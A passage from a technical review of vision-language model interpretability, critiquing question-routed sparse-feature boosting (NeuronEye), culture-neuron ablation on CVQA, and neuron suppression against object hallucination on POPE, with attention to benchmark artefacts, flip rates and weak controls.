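where $\overline{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on the other task, $B$ is the range of possible scores and $H$ is the maximum length of the answer in tokens. For one-token answers scored from 0 to 1, an average divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a change of less than 1 point, the divergence would have to be below 0.0002. The bound assumes that the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most likely word, even a tiny change can flip an answer when two words are nearly tied.

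In practice, the losses may be much smaller than the bound. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on examples from earlier tasks led to the least forgetting of the methods it compared, even when the model had generated those examples itself.

HONES could add such a penalty without new data, because the 2,000 tuning photographs already come with instructions for all four tasks and the KL term requires only the original model's output, not a correct answer. The 3,000 test photographs would be enough to measure the side effects if each of the four sets of factors were tested on all four tasks.

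## Boosting visual features chosen by the question

HONES applies one set of scale factors to every question in a task. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues instead choose which visual features to strengthen for each question, and change only the parts of the image where those features are active. On CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial reasoning, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 64.3% to 65.7% in LLaVA-1.6-7B (also called LLaVA-NeXT). In the LLaVA model, accuracy rose 12.1 points on one type of question but fell 8.3 points on another.

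Earlier work on steering had already used edits that depend on the input. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) wanted LLaVA-1.5 to refuse requests for help with crimes but to recommend a professional when asked for medical advice. No single steering vector suits both cases, so they trained a small network to predict a vector from the hidden state of the input's last token. They added this vector to the tokens of the answer, whereas Yan and colleagues edit the image tokens.

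### Learning and grouping the features

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the image tokens at layer 8 of the language model, using the VQA v2 training set. For a token with the vector $x$, the sparse code $z$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ are

$$z = \text{Top}_{32}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\text{Top}_{32}$ keeps only the 32 largest entries. The code has 32 times as many entries as $x$, or 114,688 features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and at most 32 are active at each token.

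After discarding features active on fewer than three images, the team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label each remaining feature from the image regions that activate it most. They grouped features with similar labels into 64 clusters, such as "human" and "apparel". A cluster can contain well over a thousand features, so it is more like a broad theme than a single concept. The grouping also depends entirely on the labels, and Xu and colleagues found that short descriptions predicted the activity of LLaVA-1.5's native neurons poorly.

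### From the question to the patches

A small network called the router scores each cluster from 0 to 1 using the hidden states of the text tokens, and the method keeps the five highest-scoring clusters. To train the router, the team had Claude mark the relevant clusters for 5,000 VQA v2 questions and checked about a fifth of these labels by hand.

A second network scores the clusters from the image tokens. If the router gives a cluster the score $q$ and the second network gives it $v$, training adds a penalty of

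$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v - q)\,\ln\frac{v}{q} .$$

The penalty is 0.007 for scores of 0.8 and 0.7, but 0.42 for scores of 0.8 and 0.2. This discourages the router from choosing clusters that fit the question but have no support in the image. After training, only the router's scores determine which clusters are chosen.

The method then looks for each selected cluster in the image. It adds up the activations of the cluster's features at each patch $p$,

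$$a_p^{(c)} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}_c} z_{p,j} ,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_c$ is the set of features in cluster $c$, and takes the 60 patches with the highest sums. For the question "Are all the players wearing black shirts?", the printed example shows these patches mostly on people and their clothes.

### Differences from a scale factor

Yan and colleagues do not simply multiply the selected features by a factor. They keep only the selected cluster's part of the code, $z_c$, and add a learned correction $\Delta z$ that depends on the question. They then convert the result back into ordinary vectors, weight each cluster by its router score $q_c$, and add up the clusters:

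$$R = \sum_c q_c\, W_{\text{dec}}\,(z_c + \Delta z) .$$

Finally, they add this evidence to the states $H$ of the selected patches through an attention step:

$$H' = H + \gamma\,\text{LN}\!\left(W_o\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V\right), \qquad Q = W_q H,\; K = W_k R,\; V = W_v R .$$

Each selected patch receives a weighted average of the evidence, some of which can come from other patches. LN is layer normalisation, which brings the result to a standard length, and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 0.75.

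So a patch can change in ways that rescaling cannot produce. The correction $\Delta z$ can activate a feature that was at zero, and the matrices $W_v$ and $W_o$ can map a feature's direction to a completely different one. The size of the edit also no longer follows the activation, because layer normalisation makes the update about equally long whether the features are weakly or strongly active.

The method trains 107 million parameters, whereas HONES learned one factor for each of at most a few thousand neurons. This makes it closer to fine-tuning a small module that takes sparse features as input than to rescaling neurons. A gain could therefore come mostly from the added module and its training rather than from the features.

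### Damping the dominant directions

Yan and colleagues expected a side effect. Boosting a few concepts could make the image tokens vary mainly along a few directions and drown out weaker cues, such as an object's position. To counter this, they edit the tokens again at layer 20. They subtract the average token to get $\bar{H}$, find the two directions along which the tokens vary most, and remove a fraction $\eta$ of the variation along them:

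$$H' = H - \eta\,\bar{H}\,V_2 V_2^\top ,$$

where the columns of $V_2$ are the two directions. This step is ordinary rescaling, applied to directions instead of neurons, with a factor of $1-\eta$. Training starts with $\eta$ at about 0.05, so a component of 10 becomes 9.5, and then adjusts it. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) used a similar operation to remove dominant directions from word vectors.

The two directions are calculated separately for each image from all of its tokens. They may be unrelated to the features boosted at layer 8, so measurements are needed to determine whether damping repairs that side effect.

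### Gains and losses on CV-Bench

For *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) built CV-Bench from image collections that already had detailed annotations, and inspected each question by hand. Counting questions offer several numbers to choose from. Relation questions ask where one object is relative to another, such as left or right. Depth questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, and distance questions ask which is closer to a third object. These last three types have two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50% on them.

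| Type | Questions | Qwen2.5-VL before | After | Change | LLaVA-1.6 before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counting | 788 | 67.1 | 67.9 | +0.8 | 63.3 | 55.0 | −8.3 |
| relation | 650 | 87.2 | 89.5 | +2.3 | 63.3 | 75.4 | +12.1 |
| depth | 600 | 87.2 | 87.0 | −0.2 | 77.8 | 74.5 | −3.3 |
| distance | 600 | 76.2 | 85.7 | +9.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 | +6.9 |
| all | 2,638 | 78.5 | 81.6 | +3.1 | 64.3 | 65.7 | +1.4 |

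The scores after the edit are averages over three training runs. In Qwen2.5-VL, distance questions account for about three-quarters of the overall gain. In LLaVA-1.6, the edit gained about 120 correct answers on relation and distance questions and lost about 85 on counting and depth, for a net gain of only 35.

The edit made little difference on two more general tests, RealWorldQA and MMStar, where scores changed by −0.9 to +0.5 points. On BLINK, a set of visual puzzles, the overall score rose by 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6 in LLaVA-1.6. The paper highlights Qwen2.5-VL's gain of 8.3 points on BLINK's multi-view puzzles, which ask whether a camera moved left or right. BLINK has only 133 of these puzzles, according to the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, so correct answers rose from 74 to 85.

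The unedited model's score of 74 out of 133 (55.6%) is suspicious. *SpatialThinker* (2025), which trained models to reason about space, lists 44.4% for the same model, or 59 correct answers. The two scores add up to exactly 133, as they would if the model had answered "left" to every puzzle in one test and "right" to every puzzle in the other. Seven of the eight rival methods that Yan and colleagues tested also scored exactly 55.6%. The unedited model was therefore probably not using the pictures, and the edit may have mainly stopped it from repeating one answer.

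#### Sensitivity to the test format

Scores on CV-Bench also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. *SpatialThinker* reports an average of 68.6% for unedited Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ten points below the figure in *NeuronEye*. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) found that changing only the prompt raised this model's score on relation questions from 78.7% to 86.3%. Yan and colleagues compared all methods under the same protocol, so the comparison is fair, but an edit can still raise the score by improving the model's performance on one question format.

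Chodavarapu therefore asked each relation question twice, once with the options in each order. Unedited LLaVA-NeXT chose the same answer both times on only 73% of the questions. Averaging over both orders reduced LLaVA-1.5's gain from fine-tuning to 3.2 points, down from 6.7, but hardly changed LLaVA-NeXT's much larger gain. The same check would show how much of the 12.1-point gain in *NeuronEye* comes from better spatial judgement and how much from a new preference for one of the options.

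### Random clusters and other controls

The team ran its main controls on Qwen2.5-VL only. The table gives accuracy on CV-Bench.

| Version | All | Counting | Distance | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 78.5 | 67.1 | 76.2 | 87.2 |
| fine-tuning alone | 76.5 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 86.5 |
| random clusters, no damping | 78.6 | 67.6 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| damping alone | 78.6 | 67.3 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
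| dense attention with damping | 79.4 | 66.2 | 79.5 | 88.8 |
| boosting alone | 80.9 | 66.8 | 84.0 | 89.5 |
| boosting with damping | 81.6 | 67.9 | 85.7 | 89.5 |

Training the added modules without the sparse features lowered accuracy, so the gain does not come simply from training on 5,000 more VQA questions. The same control is missing for LLaVA-1.6, where it matters even more. Chodavarapu found that fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT on attribute, counting and part–whole questions raised its relation score by 5.4 points with the answer options in the benchmark's own order, even though none of the training questions were about spatial relations. Some of LLaVA-1.6's 12.1-point gain could also come from fine-tuning on more questions.

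The random-cluster control is better than the random-neuron controls in the earlier studies because it changes only the grouping and keeps the sparse features, the router and the injection step. With random clusters, the gain of 2.4 points from boosting alone nearly disappears, so grouping features by meaning matters. But the control doesn't isolate the role of the question, since a router can hardly learn which random clusters are relevant. The team could have tested that role by using the meaningful clusters selected for a different question.

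The dense version uses ordinary hidden states instead of sparse features in the attention step. It achieves about 30% of the overall gain and 70% of the gain on relation questions. The sparse features seem to matter most for distance questions, where the dense version achieves only a third of the gain.

Damping alone has almost no effect. Adding it to boosting raises the overall score by 0.7 points and the counting score by 1.1, turning a 0.3-point loss on counting into a 0.8-point gain. We would expect this if damping protected weaker cues, but 1.1 points is about nine questions, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points. LLaVA-1.6 lost 8.3 points on counting even with damping, so damping is at best a partial remedy.

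#### The choice of layer and number of clusters

Boosting at layer 8 gave the best overall score, followed by layer 4 with 80.5%. Layers 12, 16 and 20 gave scores between 78.3% and 79.0%, close to the unedited model's. Yan and colleagues suggest that features at layer 4 are not yet abstract enough for the router, and that later layers have lost spatial detail. Using 32 clusters instead of 64 gave 80.4%, and using 128 gave 80.3%.

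These comparisons use the same benchmark questions as the main result, so the 3.1-point gain is the best of several settings and probably somewhat too high. The neighbouring settings still gain about two points, which suggests most of the improvement is not due to this selection. The multi-view result is more fragile, falling from 63.9% to 57.2–57.8% at those settings.

### Why counting got worse in LLaVA-1.6

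Yan and colleagues attribute the losses in LLaVA-1.6 to differences in "visual tokenization and patch granularity", which affect how well the features' activations line up with image regions. They did not test this, but other figures give it some support.

LLaVA-1.6 uses 2,880 tokens for a 672 × 672 pixel image, according to Tong and colleagues. Qwen2.5-VL uses one token for each 28 × 28 pixel square, or about 390 for a 640 × 480 photograph. The method boosts 60 tokens per cluster in both models, which is about 15% of the image in Qwen2.5-VL but only 2% in LLaVA-1.6. If a photograph shows ten chairs that cover 20 tokens each, 60 tokens are enough for only three of them, and boosting just those three may well make the model count fewer than ten.

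*Counting Circuits* (2026) fits this account. It describes early layers extracting visual features, middle layers passing the information on, and later layers combining it into a number. Boosting the visual features of some of the chairs at layer 8 would change what the later layers combine.

Further support comes from tests of methods that speed up a model by dropping or merging image tokens. Yan and colleagues tested five on Qwen2.5-VL, and each harmed counting and depth more than distance and relation. The most damaging, SparseVLM, lowered scores by 12.8 points on counting and 12.5 on depth, but only 0.9 on relation. Counting and depth are also the two question types that got worse in LLaVA-1.6. They may depend on more of the image, so an edit that emphasises a small part of it could harm them in a similar way.

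Poorly chosen settings could also explain the LLaVA-1.6 results, because the team compared layers only on Qwen2.5-VL. Boosting visual features at layer 12 of that model raised distance by 3.3 points but lowered counting by 1.9 and depth by 1.5, the same directions as in LLaVA-1.6. Trying other layers and more patches per cluster on LLaVA-1.6 would help separate these explanations.

#### Spatial gains without counting losses

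Similarly, other ways of improving spatial answers have lowered counting scores. In *SpatialThinker*, ordinary fine-tuning on about 7,000 spatial questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's distance score from 66.0% to 77.7% but cut its counting score from 55.9% to 33.3%. Chodavarapu's fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's relation score but lowered its counting score from 53.3% to 48.2%.

But a model can get better at spatial relations without getting worse at counting. *SpatialThinker* reached 76.2% on distance and 68.7% on counting with reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for describing the right number of objects. LLaVA-NeXT lost 8.3 points on counting in *NeuronEye*, but when Chodavarapu fine-tuned it on 682 spatial questions, its counting score rose from 63.1% to 67.3% and its relation score, averaged over both option orders, rose from 62.8% to 87.1%. The counting loss in *NeuronEye*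 therefore probably comes from the particular edit and not from a limit of the model.

### Medical images

The team also tested the edited Qwen2.5-VL on a small version of *OmniMedVQA* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions built from 73 medical image datasets. Overall accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%, and accuracy fell on all five types of question. The losses ranged from 0.4 points on identifying anatomy to 5.5 on a mixed group of other biological attributes, with a loss of 2.8 on diagnosing diseases.

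Yan and colleagues explain that the features and clusters come from everyday photographs and may not cover medical concepts. This is plausible, and the design makes the problem worse. The router always selects five clusters, even if none suits an X-ray, and layer normalisation gives the update its usual length even where the selected features are barely active.

The explanation is still untested. Learning the features from medical images would be the most direct test, and boosting the random clusters would be an easier one. If boosting random clusters lowered medical accuracy just as much, the cause would be the disturbance itself, not the missing concepts. A simple safeguard would be to skip the edit when no cluster gets a high score.

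### Time and memory

This edit has to be calculated for every image and question, unlike a fixed scale factor. It increased the time per answer from 0.382 to 0.457 seconds (about 20%) and peak memory from 16.9 to 23.9 gigabytes (42%). Damping accounts for only about a thousandth of a second.

The paper reports that the added trainable modules equal 1.41% of the model's size. This figure excludes the sparse autoencoder, which is already frozen when those modules are trained and adds another 822 million parameters, or 10.8%. Applying the method to a new model would also require training a new autoencoder, labeling its features and training a new router.

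## Switching off neurons tied to particular cultures

Huo and colleagues ablated the neurons for satellite images and then tested the model only on questions about satellite images. Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that are active mainly on questions about one culture, ablated them, and measured accuracy on both that culture and the others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points on the same culture and 0.6 on other cultures. Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers changed, which reveals side effects that don't show up in accuracy.

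### Questions about 25 cultures

The questions come from a dataset that Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CVQA*. It has 10,374 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options, about 5,239 images from 30 countries. People familiar with each culture wrote the questions in the local language and in English, and used their own photographs where they could. One image shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery, and the question asks on which occasion people usually eat it.

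CVQA sorts the questions into 39 country–language pairs, such as Ireland–Irish. Zhao and colleagues pooled the six Indian pairs, the four Indonesian pairs and the seven Spanish-speaking pairs, and kept the other 22 separate, which gives 25 cultures. They used only the English versions of the questions, because otherwise a neuron that responds to the Japanese language could look like a neuron for Japanese culture. They used 5,178 questions to find the neurons and the remaining 5,196 to test the model.

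The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of LLaVA-1.6 that uses the language model Mistral-7B, and Pangea-7B, which its developers trained to cover many languages. On the test half, the unedited Qwen model's accuracies for the 25 cultures average about 57%, where guessing would score 25%. (The paper's own average row gives 64%, which doesn't match the figures above it.)

### Five ways to choose the neurons

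The team ran each model on the first half of the questions and kept only those it answered correctly. For each neuron and each culture $c$, they then calculated a firing rate $P_c$, the share of image and text tokens at which the gate part of the activation is positive. They compared five ways of choosing 1% of the language model's neurons, or about 5,300 neurons in Qwen:

- Random selection picks one set at random and uses it for every culture.
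- Frequency selection picks the neurons with the highest $P_c$.
- Entropy selection favours neurons with uneven firing rates across cultures, much as Huo and colleagues did for image domains.
- Mean-difference selection picks the neurons whose $P_c$ is furthest from their average over all cultures, in either direction.
- Contrastive Activation Margin (ConAct), the team's own method, compares a neuron's highest firing rate with its second highest.

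If $P^{(1)}$ is the neuron's highest firing rate and $P^{(2)}$ the second highest, the ConAct score is

$$\text{ConAct} = P^{(1)} - P^{(2)} .$$

The neuron counts only towards the culture with the highest rate. With two classes, the score is the difference between the two rates. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) uses this two-class score to study how audio models judge cognitive impairment from speech.

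The table works through four neurons with invented firing rates, and shows how three of the methods would score them for Japan.

| Neuron | Japan | South Korea | Norway | Frequency | Mean difference | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.14 | **0.20** |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | **0.24** | – |
| D | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | **0.95** | 0.01 | 0.01 |

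Frequency selection ranks neuron D first, although D is active almost all the time. Mean-difference selection ranks neuron C first because C is unusually inactive on questions about Japan. ConAct ranks neuron A first, and it gives neuron B a low score because B is nearly as active on questions about South Korea as on questions about Japan.

Under ConAct, a neuron that is very active on two cultures and inactive on the other 23 therefore scores low for both, even though it may carry knowledge the two share. ConAct also never selects the same neuron for more than one culture, while the other methods can.

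### Same culture and other cultures

For each culture, the team set the chosen neurons to zero and tested the model on all 25 cultures. The table gives the average change in accuracy (in percentage points) and the flip rate (the percentage of answers that changed). "Same" means the neurons and the test questions belong to the same culture, and "other" means they belong to different ones.

| Model | Selection | Accuracy: same | Accuracy: other | Flips: same | Flips: other |
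|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | random | −0.19 | – | 4.7 | – |
| | frequency | +0.96 | +1.07 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| | mean difference | −4.64 | −1.31 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | 12.6 | 4.3 |
| Pangea | random | +1.02 | – | 6.5 | – |
| | frequency | +1.00 | +0.89 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| | entropy | −0.74 | −0.37 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| | mean difference | −4.20 | −1.34 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
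| | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | random | −0.50 | – | 7.0 | – |
| | frequency | −2.50 | −2.74 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| | entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| | mean difference | −1.46 | −0.53 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The ConAct results in Qwen are the clearest sign of specificity in the ablation experiments so far. Switching off the neurons for a culture affects answers to questions about that culture, but on questions about other cultures it changes no more answers than switching off random neurons does (4.3% against 4.7%). General damage to the model would have lowered accuracy on all cultures by a similar amount. This is also a stricter test than a random control, because the control neurons are those for other cultures, chosen by the same method.

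In LLaVA, ablating the entropy neurons lowers scores by 4.4 points on both the same culture and other cultures, so these neurons matter for answering questions in general, or at least questions of this kind. Without the test on other cultures, entropy would have seemed the best method for finding culture neurons in LLaVA, because it produces the largest drop on the same culture.

Zhao and colleagues used only one random set of neurons for each model, which weakens their random control. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026), which uses ConAct to find neurons for emotions, averages over five random sets. The choice of set can matter. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) ablated ten random sets in a 27-billion-parameter text model, and its scores on a test of cultural knowledge had a standard deviation of 7 points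 across them.

### How accuracy hides changed answers

Ablating the most frequently active neurons in Qwen raised accuracy by about one point, but it changed 17% of the answers, more than the ConAct ablation that lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how many answers an edit changes.

To see how this can happen, let $g$ be the share of answers that go from wrong to right, $l$ the share that go from right to wrong, and $m$ the share that go from one wrong option to another. Then

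$$\text{accuracy change} = g - l, \qquad \text{flip rate} = g + l + m .$$

Gains and losses cancel in the first sum but not in the second, and accuracy ignores $m$ altogether.

Zhao and colleagues do not report the three shares separately, but research on compressed language models allows a rough estimate. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) stored the weights of text models with fewer bits and compared the answers before and after. They define flips more narrowly, as $g + l$, and report that including $m$ would raise the count by 43% on MMLU, a test with four options per question. If the same ratio holds here, the changes in Qwen for every 1,000 questions would be about as follows:

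| Change | Answers |
|---|---|
| wrong to right | 64 |
| right to wrong | 55 |
| wrong to another wrong option | 51 |
| total | 170 |

Gains and losses nearly balance, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that when a model is wrong, its first choice usually leads the second by less than when it is right, so a small disturbance is more likely to change the answer. In one compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. The estimate for Qwen implies a similar ratio, with about 27% of the wrong answers changing and 10% of the right ones.

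Zhao and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose by one point because the ablation may have removed neurons that carry misleading cues. But in Pangea, ablating random neurons raised accuracy just as much (1.02 points, against 1.00 for frequency selection), so the gain needs no special explanation. In LLaVA, ablating the most frequently active neurons lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

Even if the score stays level, changed answers matter to anyone who relied on one of the 55 that were right before. They can also be a warning about other tasks. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips were noticeably worse at writing free-form conversational replies, even though their accuracy on multiple-choice tests had barely changed.

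#### What a flip rate depends on

A flip rate depends on the questions as well as the edit. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived a simple approximation for small disturbances of a model's choice of the next word:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, d .$$

Here $d$ is the average shift in the gap between the top two words' log-probabilities, and $\rho$ measures how many decisions are nearly tied. The factor of one half appears because only shifts towards the second word can change the choice. Suppose 3% of decisions have a gap below 0.1, so $\rho$ is about 0.3, and the edit shifts the gap by 0.3 on average. The flip rate is then about 4.5%. With twice as many near-ties, the same edit would change 9% of the answers.

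A higher flip rate in LLaVA than in Qwen could therefore simply mean that LLaVA has more near-ties. Comparing same and other cultures avoids this problem because both averages cover the same test questions.

Some answers may also change without any edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, measures this "noise floor" by rerunning the unedited model with different batch sizes, which slightly changes the rounding. Zhao and colleagues always took the model's most likely word, which rules out random sampling, but they do not report a noise floor. Reporting one would help show how much of the 4.7% for random neurons comes from the ablation.

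### Weak selectivity in LLaVA

In LLaVA, ablating the ConAct neurons lowered the score by 1.4 points on the culture they were tied to and by 0.6 points on others. The 0.8-point difference is about 40 of the 5,196 answers and could plausibly be due to chance. Mean-difference selection did slightly better, with a difference of 0.9 points.

One reason may be that LLaVA has few neurons that respond to only some cultures. The team counted neurons whose firing rate has a standard deviation across cultures larger than its mean, which requires a neuron to be nearly inactive on many cultures. These make up 12.3% of neurons in Qwen and 9.6% in Pangea, but only 0.03% in LLaVA. Firing rates in LLaVA vary at least as much in absolute terms, with an average standard deviation of 0.020 against 0.015 in Qwen, so the difference seems to be that LLaVA's neurons are rarely inactive.

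The agreement between Qwen and Pangea is also weaker evidence than it would be if the two models were unrelated. Pangea's language model is Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL, and the selected neurons are in similar layers in both. LLaVA's language model comes from a different family. The clear result may therefore be specific to Qwen models.

### Links between cultures

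Ablating one culture's neurons sometimes affects answers to questions about a related culture. In Qwen, ablating the neurons for Egypt had a marked effect on answers to questions from the Oromo part of the Ethiopian data. Zhao and colleagues point out that both cultures are African, but among 600 pairs of different cultures, a few related pairs would stand out by chance.

The team chose neurons separately for each of the seven Spanish-speaking countries. Ablating a country's neurons lowered the score on its own questions by 6.8 points for Mexico, 5.1 for Chile and 2.3 for Uruguay. Ablating one country's neurons often changed between 7.5% and 12% of the answers about another, compared with an average of 4.3% between cultures in the main experiment. This suggests that these countries share neurons, even though ConAct is biased against selecting shared ones.

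Text-only models show a similar pattern. Yamamoto and colleagues chose neurons using a gradient score similar to the one Schwettmann and colleagues used for captions, and tested six models on 16 cultures. Ablating the neurons for Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain. The same order across several models is better evidence of a link than one pair in a single model.

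There is less agreement about entropy-based selection in text-only models. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) found that ablating neurons chosen by entropy made a culture's own texts harder for the model to predict and hardly affected other cultures' texts. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the locations of these neurons, and found that ablating them had a negligible effect on question answering. The two groups measured different things, but Yamamoto and colleagues' ablation result matches the effect of entropy selection in Qwen and Pangea.

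### Small test sets

The results for individual cultures are based on fewer answers than the averages, which draw on thousands. The cultures that the team did not pool have between 100 and 203 test questions each, so a single answer can change a culture's accuracy by up to one percentage point.

In the separate results for India, ablating the neurons for Marathi speakers raised accuracy on their own questions by 4.0 points, a net gain of four answers out of 101. Ablating the neurons for Hindi speakers lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, or two answers. Zhao and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the Hindi neurons are more specific, but a difference of two answers is too small to support that.

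The sets used to find the neurons are even smaller, because the team used only questions the model answered correctly. Pangea answered 22 of the 101 questions about Japan correctly in that half, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of those 22 answers may have been lucky guesses, and the team identified the "Japan neurons" from those 22 questions alone. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* guards against this by keeping a recording only if the model answers correctly with the options in either order and by a clear margin.

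On questions about Sri Lanka, the unedited Pangea scored 33.9% in the first half and 62.0% in the second. A random split of 225 questions would very rarely produce a difference of 28 percentage points.

CVQA has about two questions per image, and Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they kept questions about the same image together. If they split the questions at random, roughly half of the test questions would show an image that was also used to select neurons. Some of the selected neurons could then respond to particular photographs, and ablating them would lower accuracy on that culture more than on others even if they had nothing to do with the culture in general. Splitting the data by image would rule this out.

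### Country–language pairs as a stand-in for culture

Romero and colleagues describe CVQA as a proxy that tests common local knowledge, such as dishes, places and history. They note that it does not capture differences between cities or age groups. The grouping is also uneven. India counts as one culture in the main experiment and Ethiopia as two, and the only data from France come from Breton speakers.

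The questions differ between countries in other ways. Romero and colleagues warn that some groups wrote simple questions about what something is, while others wrote ones that need deeper knowledge. Contributors also did not have to balance the ten subject categories. If one country's questions are mostly about food and another's about landmarks, a neuron that responds to plates of food could be mistaken for one tied to the first country. Comparing only food questions across countries would test this directly.

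Yamamoto and colleagues used two filters that would also have been useful here. The first subtracts each neuron's score on prompts with answer options but no question, which removes neurons that help with the test format. The second uses simple reading exercises, whose answer is a country mentioned in the text, to find and remove neurons that mainly respond to country names. Without this second filter, a "Japan neuron" may just respond to the word "Japanese". They also argue that firing rates are a poor guide to culture, because most words in a text about a culture aren't cultural. The same must be true of most patches in a photograph.

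Zhao and colleagues measured side effects only on questions from CVQA, and did not test captions, ordinary VQA questions or text without images. In the text-only experiments, ablating neurons that matter for all cultures also affected other abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on a test of common sense from 76.7% to 52.0%, while ablating random neurons lowered it to 72.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also only set neurons to zero, so we don't know whether doubling the activations of a culture's neurons would improve answers about that culture. The harm from ablating them is not enough to predict this, since amplifying object neurons brought only small gains. If amplification did help, the same 25-by-25 comparison would show whether it made answers about other cultures worse.

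## Suppressing neurons behind objects that are not in the image

Zhao and colleagues switched neurons off to find out what they do. Other researchers suppress parts of a model to stop object hallucination, in which the model describes something that is not in the picture. Two studies from 2026 report less hallucination after rescaling. In the first, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects rose by about three percentage points. In the second, the models' false claims fell by up to 14 points, but the share of real objects they missed rose by at least as much.

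### The yes-or-no test POPE

Both studies use POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced. It has 500 MS COCO photographs with six questions each, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions ask about an object in the picture and half about an absent one. Of its three versions, the random one picks the absent objects at random, the popular one uses the most common objects in the collection, and the adversarial one uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

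Two rates describe a model's answers. The correct-"yes" rate $y$ is the share of present objects for which it answers "yes", and the false-"yes" rate $f$ is the share of absent objects for which it does. Papers on hallucination often report only $f$, which can mislead. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones, and we compare two edits:

| | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy |
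|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 90 | 20 | 85% |
| edit that improves sight | 94 | 8 | 93% |
| edit that favours "no" | 78 | 8 | 85% |

Both edits cut the false claims about absent objects from 20 to 8, so they look equally good on those questions. However, a model that answered "no" to everything would make no false claims at all. Only the questions about present objects show that the second edit just made the model less likely to say "yes" to any question. Accuracy gives a hint of this, because if it stays level while false claims fall, the model must have lost one correct "yes" answer for each false claim removed.

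In 2023, pushing models towards "no" was arguably the right correction, because the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, leans slightly towards "no". Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that it answered "yes" to 45% of these questions. It missed objects that were present (326 of 1,500) more often than it reported objects that were absent (182 of 1,500).

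They also found that POPE scores depend on how the evaluator reads the answer. POPE's main score, F1, is $2y/(1+y+f)$ when half of the objects are present. One shortcut ignores the written answer and compares the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, lowercase "yes" and "no" without a leading space. LLaVA-1.5 never outputs either entry at that position, because its answers begin with a space and a capital letter. On the adversarial questions, the shortcut gave an F1 of 76.1, while including the other spellings gave 82.2 for the same answers. Five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed report gains smaller than this 6.1-point difference, and none of the six states how it read the answers. POPE scores are therefore hard to compare between papers, but comparisons within a paper are fair if it uses the same method throughout.

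### An invented tennis ball

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of hallucinations in the image encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of LLaVA-1.5's encoder and got about 65,000 features, which they call neurons.

One of their photographs shows a tennis player in mid-swing on a clay court, with no ball visible. LLaVA-1.5 described a ball in the air near the racket and answered "yes" when asked whether the image contained a tennis ball. The team found that feature 3541, which responds to tennis balls, was unusually active. After they suppressed it, the model answered "no".

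The other cases follow the same pattern. A partly hidden sheep activated a dog feature, and the model reported a dog until the team set that feature to −10. A laid table with no fork activated a fork feature. In an image of a bowl of fruit, a strawberry feature led the model to call a black apple red, and the answer changed to "black" when the team suppressed that feature or amplified two apple features.

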